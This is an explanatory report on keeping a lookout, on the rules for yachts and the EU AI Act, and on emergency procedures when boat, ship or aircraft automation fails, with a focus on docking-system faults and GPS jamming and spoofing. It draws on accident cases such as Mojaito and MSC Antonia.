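The international collision regulations, or COLREGs, apply to every vessel at sea, whatever its size. Rule 5 requires a proper lookout at all times "by sight and hearing as well as by all available means" that suit the conditions. A camera system can be one of those means, so a skipper who leaves it off in fog could be at fault. But the words "as well as" make it an addition to sight and hearing, so a skipper who goes below because the cameras are on is not keeping a lookout in any ordinary sense. The duty also continues while the system holds the boat in position, because a boat that is neither anchored nor tied up is legally under way.

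Britain's Marine Accident Investigation Branch wrote of merchant ships in its 2025 annual report that "humans do not make good monitors", as quoted in Marina Civil's *MAIB urges rethink on watchkeeping in 'the digital age' as collisions persist*. The skipper of a private yacht also has no one to take over after a four-hour watch.

The American fishing vessel Sage Catherine Lane was passing through St. Marys Entrance, a narrow channel between two jetties, on autopilot while the captain, the only watchkeeper, was away from the wheelhouse. The autopilot failed, the rudder turned to port and the vessel ran aground. Depending on the autopilot in such a narrow channel was foolish, even for a minute. The NTSB concluded that a captain in the wheelhouse could have taken control, and it named the captain's decision to leave as the probable cause because it left too little time to respond.

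On 26 July 2025, the motorboat Mojaito was crossing the British Virgin Islands after a beach party, where the captain had stayed sober, according to interviews. The captain was following a GPS track saved from an earlier trip. At about 8:45 pm, the boat hit a steel channel buoy and began to sink, although the captain was licensed and at the helm and nine passengers were aboard. Everyone got off without serious injury.

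MSIRA's *Safety Investigation Report on the Collision of MV Mojaito* (2026), from the territory's accident investigators, attributed the collision to reduced situational awareness, poor public understanding of buoys and the failure to keep a proper lookout. Visibility was good, and three passengers had been given the job of keeping a lookout. The captain estimated the speed on passage at 16 knots, but the investigators put it at about 24 to 26 knots at the collision. A saved track records where a boat once went, and it can pass very close to a buoy, which also swings on its anchor. An autopilot following the same track would have had no better information.

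Having passengers help keep watch is therefore a weak safeguard if they do not know what to look for. A professional crew does not guarantee a good lookout either. In 2021, the yacht Utopia IV, with 13 crew aboard, hit and sank the tanker Tropic Breeze while overtaking it near Nassau. NTSB's *Inadequate Lookout Led to Collision between Yacht, Tank Vessel* (2023) attributed the collision to poor lookout on both vessels.

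### Which rules apply to which yacht

Apart from the COLREGs, the rules depend mainly on a yacht's length, whether it carries paying guests, and how many.

| Type of yacht | Main rules on design and equipment | Safety management system |
|---|---|---|
| Private, under 24 metres | In the EU, the Recreational Craft Directive for new boats | None |
| Private, 24 metres and over | Flag administration's rules for pleasure yachts and parts of SOLAS | Usually none |
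| Commercial, 24 metres and over, up to 12 passengers | Red Ensign Group Yacht Code, Part A, or another flag's equivalent | ISM Code from 500 gross tonnage, generally something simpler below that |
| Passenger yacht, 13 to 36 passengers | Red Ensign Group Yacht Code, Part B, or another flag's equivalent | ISM Code |

The Red Ensign Group consists of the United Kingdom, its Crown dependencies and overseas territories such as the Cayman Islands, whose registers include many of the world's large yachts. The group's code adapts the rules for merchant ships to yachts. National codes apply to smaller charter yachts. The IMO's code for autonomous ships does not cover pleasure yachts or passenger ships.

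The Recreational Craft Directive covers boats with hulls from 2.5 to 24 metres long. It sets requirements for areas including stability, steering, fuel systems and the owner's manual, but none for how reliably a boat must dock itself. Its emergency steering requirement applies to sailing boats and single-engine motorboats. AutoCaptain requires two engines, and a boat with two can in principle steer with either, but this helps less if the fault is in the electronics that control both engines.

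SOLAS is more useful for larger yachts because it requires that the crew be able to return to manual steering immediately when a ship uses an autopilot in dense traffic, poor visibility or other hazardous conditions. Flag administrations decide how far this rule applies to vessels under 150 gross tonnage, so it does not cover most private yachts.

Some countries also have rules for small craft with nobody on board. Britain's *Workboat Code Edition 3*, in force since December 2023, has an annex on remotely operated unmanned vessels under 24 metres. The annex is meant for commercial craft such as survey boats, and offers no ready-made approval for an owner who wants to send an empty yacht to the fuel dock.

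### The AI Act reaches small boats directly

The EU's AI Act treats leisure boats more strictly than aircraft or merchant ships. The Recreational Craft Directive is in Section A of Annex I, the Act's list of product laws, where the duties for high-risk systems, including human oversight under Article 14, apply directly to the provider. Aviation law and the directive on ships' equipment are in Section B, where the Act works mainly through later changes to each sector's own rules.

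An AI system on a boat counts as high-risk by this route only if it is a safety component (or itself a product under the directive) and the product needs a conformity assessment by an outside body. The Act's definition of a safety component covers components whose failure endangers people or property, which seems to fit a system that drives a boat between other boats. Whether the boat needs an outside assessment depends on its length and the waters it is designed for. A 12-metre boat for coastal or offshore use does, while builders can assess many small boats for sheltered waters themselves. A warning camera that an owner buys separately is harder to classify, because the directive covers only a short list of separately sold components and cameras are not on it.

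These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2027. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments the EU Council approved in June 2026, moved the date for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. It removed machinery from the direct regime, but recreational craft appear to have stayed in it. The delay gives makers about two more summers to sell docking systems without having to meet Article 14. After that, an on-screen warning that the captain is responsible will probably not be enough, because the Act requires the design to make oversight possible.

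### When docking control fails with people on the swim platform

Suppose a 12-metre boat with two outboard engines is backing into a berth when its docking system disengages and one engine stays in reverse. Two passengers are standing on the swim platform at the stern, ready to step ashore with the lines. They should not be there, and Bayliner's *265 Owner's Manual Supplement* forbids anyone to occupy the platform while the engines are running, but on many boats it is the natural place to step onto a dock.

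At two knots the boat covers about a metre a second. Someone who falls in three metres behind the propellers has three seconds, so the skipper cannot begin by reading the display. Drawing on the makers' instructions and ordinary seamanship, a workable order is:

1. Shout to the passengers to come inboard and hold on, and pull both control levers to neutral. On Mercury's system, moving the levers takes command away from the joystick, according to Mercury Marine's *Joystick Piloting Quick Reference*.
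2. Stop both engines if the boat does not respond at once, or if anyone is in the water. Use the safety lanyard, the emergency stop switch or the keys.
3. Count heads. Throw a float to anyone in the water and get them out before restarting. Use fenders to keep the boat off the dock, never hands or feet.
4. Restart with the levers in neutral, leave the docking system and joystick off, and try each engine gently before relying on it.
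5. If the engines cannot be trusted, get a line to the dock or the next boat. If the boat is drifting away from both, drop the anchor, provided that nobody is in the water beneath it.
6. Call for help on VHF radio channel 16. A missing or badly injured person justifies a mayday. A disabled boat with everyone safe may need only an urgency call, "pan-pan", or a call to the marina.

A second adult should make the radio call as soon as someone goes into the water. A skipper with no other adult on board has to stop the engines before making the call.

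Shifting to neutral comes first because it is the quickest movement, but it may not be enough. When Mercury's engine protection detects a fault in the gear-shift system, it leaves the gear where it was, so an engine in reverse stays in reverse. Mercury Marine's *Getting to Know the Joystick Piloting System* explains that stopping and restarting the engine returns the gear to neutral. Even in neutral, a propeller can keep turning while the boat is moving, with enough force to cause serious injury, according to the *General Information* chapter of an outboard manual.

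When people are near the propellers, stopping the engines is the right choice because a propeller can kill. The boat can then no longer steer and may hit the dock or another boat, but a collision at two knots usually causes only repairable damage.

The lanyard stops the engines only if the skipper is wearing it. On Mojaito, it was connected to the console but not to the captain, so the engines would have kept running if the collision had thrown the captain overboard. US federal law requires drivers of many boats under 26 feet to use such a link at higher speeds, but not while docking, when people are most likely to be at the stern.

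Much of the procedure depends on the skipper's preparation. Mercury Marine advises owners to practise occasionally without the joystick in case it fails, but a skipper who always uses automatic docking may never do so. The company's *Mercury 40* also recommends teaching others on board to start and operate the engine in case the skipper falls overboard.

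## What an emergency procedure for failed automation must contain

A skipper whose docking system fails can usually see the trouble, such as an engine stuck in reverse with somebody in the water. An airline crew or a ship's officer may face a failure with no visible sign, such as a false position on a chart display that looks normal, so their procedure must first help them discover the fault. Stress makes people worse at both discovering a fault and dealing with it. *The Challenge of Aviation Emergency and Abnormal Situations*, a NASA paper (Burian, Barshi and Dismukes, 2005), explains that people under stress focus narrowly on whatever looks most threatening and can hold less in mind. Well-practised physical skills, such as handling the controls, suffer much less.

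### From memory, on paper or on a screen

Memory items are emergency actions that pilots learn by heart because there may be no time to look them up. The quick reference handbook (QRH) contains printed checklists for emergencies and less serious faults. An electronic checklist shows similar steps on a cockpit screen, and on some aircraft, sensors detect the fault and bring up the matching checklist.

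Stress can make pilots forget memory items, the steps they must perform without looking at a checklist, and by 2005 several airlines and manufacturers were reducing the number of these items. To use a handbook, the crew have to find the right page and keep their place despite interruptions. One crew with a pressurisation problem struggled to read their checklist at night in oxygen masks, and realised afterwards that they should have turned on the cockpit lights sooner. Electronic checklists mark completed steps and link to the next list, but a list can appear automatically only for a fault that sensors detect.

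A checklist can also be wrong for the circumstances. Another crew followed the cockpit smoke checklist while still on the ground. As it required, they switched off a fan, but on the ground that fan was the main source of cooling for the electronics, and switching it off caused a second problem. Some emergencies also leave almost no time to read. In 1988 a Boeing 737 lost an 18-foot section of its fuselage at 24,000 feet. The crew landed 13 minutes later, having completed all or much of 17 checklists, largely from memory. One crew member recalled opening the emergency checklists only twice.

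At sea, the ISM Code requires the company to identify possible emergencies on board, write procedures for them and run a programme of drills. The bridge team usually works from a checklist in the ship's emergency manual. *Jamming and Spoofing of Global Navigation Satellite Systems (GNSS)*, published by the tanker owners' association (INTERTANKO, 2025), recommends a clear, single-page procedure for the loss of satellite positioning. Its own template fills most of two pages, which shows how hard it is to fit a complete procedure on one.

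### When the emergency matches the checklist

Burian and Barshi reviewed 107 reports of emergencies and abnormal situations from a confidential US reporting system. They called an emergency "textbook" if it generally involved one malfunction, crews practised it often in the simulator, and a good checklist existed.

| Type of emergency | Handled well | Not handled well | Share handled well |
|---|---|---|---|
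| Textbook | 19 | 3 | 86% |
| Not textbook | 6 | 79 | 7% |

The difference is striking, but it does not measure the value of a checklist. People file these reports voluntarily, typically when things have gone badly, so the percentages are not rates for aviation as a whole. Textbook emergencies were also simpler and better practised. The reviewers counted faulty materials as well as poor responses, so a bad checklist could put an emergency in both the "not textbook" row and the "not handled well" column.

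The review is better evidence about training. Burian and colleagues describe simulator sessions in which instructors present one malfunction after another, often resetting the simulator before the crew have finished handling the previous one. The checklist nearly always works, and crews rarely, if ever, meet a problem that has no checklist. This teaches crews to carry out procedures but gives them little practice in noticing when none fits.

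### How a false position arises

Signals from GPS and other global navigation satellite systems (GNSS) are very weak when they reach the earth. Jamming drowns them in radio noise, so the receiver usually loses its position. Spoofing replaces them with imitations that make the receiver calculate a false position or time. In a "carry-off" attack, the attacker matches the genuine signals, raises the power until the receiver follows the imitation, then moves the calculated position away from the true one. A receiver tracking a good imitation shows no obvious fault.

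Suppose a ship is heading north at 15 knots while its autopilot follows a line on the electronic chart, and an attacker moves the displayed position west at half a knot. The autopilot steers about two degrees to the east to keep the displayed position on the line. After an hour the ship is half a nautical mile east of its track, but the chart still shows it on the line. The officer sees a two-degree difference between the heading and the displayed course, which an ordinary current could also cause.

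According to INTERTANKO, spoofing designed to escape notice takes military-grade technology. Cruder interference makes the displayed position jump, which is much easier to spot. When the signal was lost altogether in live trials at sea, several bridge systems raised alarms in quick succession and temporarily overwhelmed the mariners, according to The Nautical Institute's *Staying alert to jamming and spoofing*.

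### How common it is, and what happened to MSC Antonia

ICAO recorded 36,253 aviation interference events from January 2023 to September 2024, and a separate working group estimated that spoofing affected 41,000 flights in one month, according to EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows*. These figures do not show a trend because one counts interference events and the other counts flights. At sea, a Georgia Tech study of 367,000 ships identified 22 spoofing hot spots, according to RNTF's *367,000-Ship Study, 22 GPS Spoofing Hot Spots* (2026).

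GPS interference also occurs far from the Baltic, the Black Sea and the Middle East, where it is best known. *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping* (Haley and Goward, 2026) describes radio calls from seven ships approaching Long Beach late on 29 January 2026. In May 2026 a King Air C90 crashed fatally on approach to Ruidoso, New Mexico, while the US military was jamming GPS in the area. The NTSB's preliminary report did not establish whether the jamming contributed, according to FlightSafety International's *GNSS Interference*.

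The container ship MSC Antonia ran aground near the Eliza Shoals, off Jeddah, Saudi Arabia, on 10 May 2025. The maritime data company Windward considered GPS spoofing the likely cause (Schuler, *GPS Spoofing Suspected in Containership's Grounding Near Jeddah Port*, 2025). The day before, several ships had reported hours of interference in the Red Sea, according to gCaptain. The MSC Antonia's broadcast position had jumped around, at one point to about 80 kilometres inland (Maritime Risk International, *Spoofing grounding*, 2025).

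MSC, the shipping company, did not publicly confirm that spoofing was the cause, according to Inside GNSS's *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing*. No official investigation appears to have been published by early December 2026. A ship normally broadcasts the position from its own satellite receiver, so the jumps in the broadcast position are good evidence of interference. They are weaker evidence of why the ship grounded, because no officer would believe a position 80 kilometres inland. A smaller error might have deceived the bridge team, but showing that it did would require the ship's recordings and the officers' testimony.

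### The response in a cockpit

Much of the procedure takes place before take-off. The FAA recommends that operators find out where interference is likely, plan for extra fuel, and plan to use conventional radio beacons and a suitable approach at the destination. The GPS Spoofing Workgroup (2024), which drew on pilots, manufacturers and other experts, suggests that crews also discuss where they are likely to enter and leave the affected area, and what they will do before, during and after spoofing.

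In flight, crews have no specific alert to distinguish jamming from spoofing, according to EASA's safety bulletin *SIB 2022-02R4* (July 2026). Jamming is usually obvious because systems lose the signal. For spoofing, EASA's *SIB 2022-02R2* (2023) lists signs such as a warning that the GPS position disagrees with the flight computer's, or an abnormal difference between ground speed and airspeed. For example, a true airspeed of 450 knots and a displayed ground speed of 150 knots would imply a 300-knot headwind, so one of the figures is almost certainly wrong.

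The crew then check their position against conventional beacons, follow the manufacturer's procedure for their aircraft, and tell air traffic control. EASA (2026) has added standard phrases for these calls. A controller can check the aircraft's position by radar, but the position the aircraft broadcasts comes from its GPS and may repeat the error. According to AVweb's *FAA Updates GNSS Interference Guide Months After First Release*, the FAA's guide favours landing approaches that use ground-based aids and warns that the effects of spoofing can persist after the aircraft leaves the area.

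Terrain warnings are the hardest part of the procedure. The warning system compares the aircraft's position with a database of high ground, so a false position can set off a "pull up" warning over flat sea or suppress one near a mountain. EASA reported in 2024 that some pilots had responded to false warnings by climbing rapidly without coordinating with controllers. Workgroup findings published by ICAO call the degraded warning system the greatest safety concern, because it does not work correctly after spoofing even when GPS returns.

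Frequent false alerts also teach crews to doubt real ones. Burian and colleagues cite a count for 1994 to 1999 in which false cargo smoke alarms outnumbered real ones by 200 to 1. They also cite a pilot's warning that crews would start to ignore the alarms. The FAA's interference guide lists mistrust of cockpit systems and delayed responses to alerts as possible effects on pilots, according to RNTF's *Updated GNSS Interference Resource Guide*. A crew who can see flat sea below in clear daylight have good reason to distrust a terrain warning. If they are in cloud and unsure of their position, they should climb and tell the controller at once.

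### The response on a bridge

According to *GNSS disruption at sea* (Arora, 2026), satellite positions feed a ship's electronic chart, autopilot, radar overlay and AIS position broadcasts. INTERTANKO considers the radar overlay one of the best ways to detect a false position near land. The officer lays the radar picture over the chart and checks whether the coastlines match. The officer can also compare the displayed speed and course with the speed log and compass, and the measured depth with the charted depth.

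Once the officer suspects interference, INTERTANKO's template proceeds roughly as follows:

- Select a position source that does not depend on satellites, then check whether any receiver or satellite system is unaffected.
- Inform the master and call a lookout.
- Check the autopilot and steer by hand if necessary.
- Turn off the AIS overlay, because other ships' positions may be false too.
- Fix the position often by radar and by eye, and give the nearest danger a wide berth.
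- Inform the company and the engine room, and stop the ship if more time is needed.
- Record the evidence and report to the authorities.

These are the right actions, but the autopilot step should come sooner. If the autopilot is following a false track, the ship moves further off course while the officer compares receivers. Looking for an unaffected receiver also works better against jamming than against spoofing, because one imitation signal can give two receivers on the same mast the same false position. Their agreement would not prove that the position is correct, just as the matching positions on Royal Majesty did not.

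Official advice increasingly treats losing GPS as a normal part of a voyage. UKMTO (2025), a British office that relays security warnings to merchant ships, advised vessels in the Red Sea and the Strait of Hormuz not to rely solely on electronic navigation or the autopilot. Hong Kong Marine Department's *Global Navigation Satellite System (GNSS) and Automatic Identification System (AIS) interferences* (2025) describes radar, charts and compasses as the most reliable means of navigation if satellite positioning fails. In October 2026, Britain's Maritime and Coastguard Agency urged the whole maritime sector, including yachts, to review its plans for working without GPS, according to Yachting Monthly's *MCA tells maritime sector to plan for life without GPS* (2026).

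### A procedure in nine steps

The cockpit and bridge responses are similar enough to suggest a general order of steps for any automation failure. This order does not replace a manufacturer's checklist for a particular fault.

1. Recognise that something is wrong. Somebody has to doubt the display, and with a false position there may be no alarm to prompt them. Crews often fail here by checking a display against another that uses the same data. In a simulator, the instructor can shift the position slowly, without notice, and time how long the crew take to object.

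2. Keep the craft safe. A safe altitude, a turn towards open water or a lower speed gives the crew time to think. The usual mistake is for everyone to work on the fault while nobody flies or keeps a lookout. A good drill places a hazard nearby and requires one person to take charge of the flight path or steering, and say so, before anyone opens a checklist.

3. Identify who or what has control. The crew need to know the active mode, the data it uses and, for a remotely operated craft, which control station is in command. In 1991 ice damaged the engines of an MD-81 airliner at Gottröra, Sweden, and an automatic system raised the power, which contributed to the failure of both. Neither the pilots nor the airline knew that the system existed. On a quiet watch in the simulator, an instructor can cover the mode display and ask the officer which mode is active.

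4. Disconnect or isolate the faulty part. This stops a bad command or bad data from reaching the controls. The danger is a switch that removes more than the crew expect, as the 737 MAX's cut-out switches also removed the pilots' electric trim. Crews should practise on controls that feel like the real ones, and state what each switch will disconnect before they use it.

5. Use an independent source. The crew need information that the same fault cannot have corrupted, such as a radar range, a visual bearing or a standby instrument. A second GPS receiver does not qualify. To practise, the officer fixes the ship's position with the satellite display covered, then uncovers it and compares. Independent sources also need upkeep ashore, and three UN agencies have asked governments to maintain conventional navigation aids, according to MarineLink.

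6. Tell others. Controllers, nearby ships, the cabin crew and the engine room can help or keep clear. A busy crew may call too late, and an automatic message may be wrong, as it was when Garmin Autoland announced an incapacitated pilot in Colorado. Burian and colleagues point out that one instructor cannot run the simulator and also play all these people realistically, so the drill needs extra staff.

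7. Decide whether to continue. The aim is to compare the remaining equipment with what the rest of the journey demands. Commercial pressure can distort this decision. Before Alaska Airlines flight 261 crashed in 2000, a dispatcher who probably did not grasp how serious the fault was told the captain that diverting to Los Angeles could mean a delay of an hour or more. The captain replied that he was worried about flying past suitable airports. In a drill, someone can play the company and press the crew to keep to the schedule.

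8. Restore the system only after checks. A fault can return when the crew reconnect the system, as both Lion Air's and Ethiopian Airlines' pilots found with the stabiliser motor. After spoofing, a receiver may look normal but still hold false data. INTERTANKO wants officers to confirm the satellite position by radar or manual fixes before they rely on it again, and to check that the clocks have reset. The instructor can return a signal that looks healthy but is still a mile out.

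9. Preserve the data. Investigators need them, and so does the next crew. Before the Lion Air crash, the previous crew's fault report had left out the stick shaker. INTERTANKO asks for the place, time and duration of any interference, with photographs or screenshots. After a drill, a second crew should try to work out what happened from the first crew's notes alone.

A lone watch officer should call the master at the first serious doubt, because a second person makes every later step easier. INTERTANKO recommends that crews hold regular drills for satellite failure, separate from those for a failed chart display, and that masters adapt them to their ships. MSCIO (2025), a maritime security centre, suggests holding a drill before the ship enters an affected area. SOLAS already requires an emergency steering drill every three months, and a crew could practise responding to a false position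 in the same session. For airlines, EASA's *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage* calls for recurrent ground training to cover the subject. Such training can teach pilots the signs but gives them no practice in spotting them while flying.

### When switching off is the wrong first action

Crews should disconnect automation at once if it is taking the craft towards danger or counteracting their commands, as it was on HMNZS Manawanui. In 1996 a blocked pitot tube gave the captain's display and the autopilot of a Boeing 757 a false airspeed. The autopilot raised the nose to 18 degrees and the automatic throttles cut the power. Both pilots agreed that the standby airspeed indicator was right but never tried to fly by hand using it. The first officer selected another autopilot mode to hold the altitude, but there was too little power to hold it, and the aircraft crashed.

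A false GPS position usually calls for a smaller step. An airliner's autopilot can hold a heading and altitude without GPS, so the crew can stop following the programmed route and leave the autopilot flying while they work out where they are. On a ship, the officer can switch from following a track to holding a compass heading, but should still check the gyrocompass because it may use satellite data to correct for speed and latitude.

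Switching off all the automation would give the crew another demanding task. After cockpit displays failed on one flight, a pilot reported that both pilots had become "very absorbed" in flying by hand because they did not do it often.

For some vessels, disconnecting the automation creates an immediate danger. A ship supporting divers may use dynamic positioning, in which computers control the thrusters to hold it in place. If the operator turned this off, the ship would drift while divers were below. If interference corrupts the satellite data, the operator should instead reject that data and hold position with another reference, such as acoustic beacons on the seabed. *GNSS jamming and spoofing* (2026), from the marine contractors' association IMCA, describes interference as routine in certain regions, so the second reference has to be working before the divers go down.

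### With nobody aboard

On a crewless ship, software or someone ashore has to carry out each of the nine steps. Recognizing a failure is harder from a control room, because the operator's chart shows the position that the ship reports. If that position is false, it misleads both the operator and the autopilot. The ship therefore needs to check its satellite position automatically against radar, depth and speed, and raise an alert when they don't match. The control room could also ask a coastal radar station for an independent position, if the company has arranged this before the voyage.

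A false position can also make the fallback state unsafe. A ship programmed to circle in a waiting area might circle over a reef, and a drone on its lost-link route might fly towards high ground. At least one fallback should work without satellite positioning. A ship could slow down, use radar to keep away from land, and anchor if the depth allows. An inertial unit, which calculates movement from acceleration and rotation, can help for a while, but INTERTANKO warns that on a ship it may drift by up to a nautical mile an hour, which may be acceptable in mid-ocean but not beside a shoal. An aircraft cannot stop and wait for an accurate position, so it needs another way to find a runway and land.

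One attack might also disable several safeguards. False satellite time can disrupt communication networks, so a ship could lose its data link and its true position at the same time. It may also keep broadcasting the false position to other vessels. The operator should warn those vessels by voice radio, or ask the coastguard to do so if the link to the ship is down.

The software should not return to satellite positioning just because the signal looks normal. If the link is working, a named operator should approve the return after checking the position independently. If it is not, the ship should stay in its fallback state until other sensors have matched the satellite position for a set time. Nobody is on the bridge to photograph the screens, so the ship must also save the receiver's raw data and the radar picture, and send copies ashore as soon as it can.
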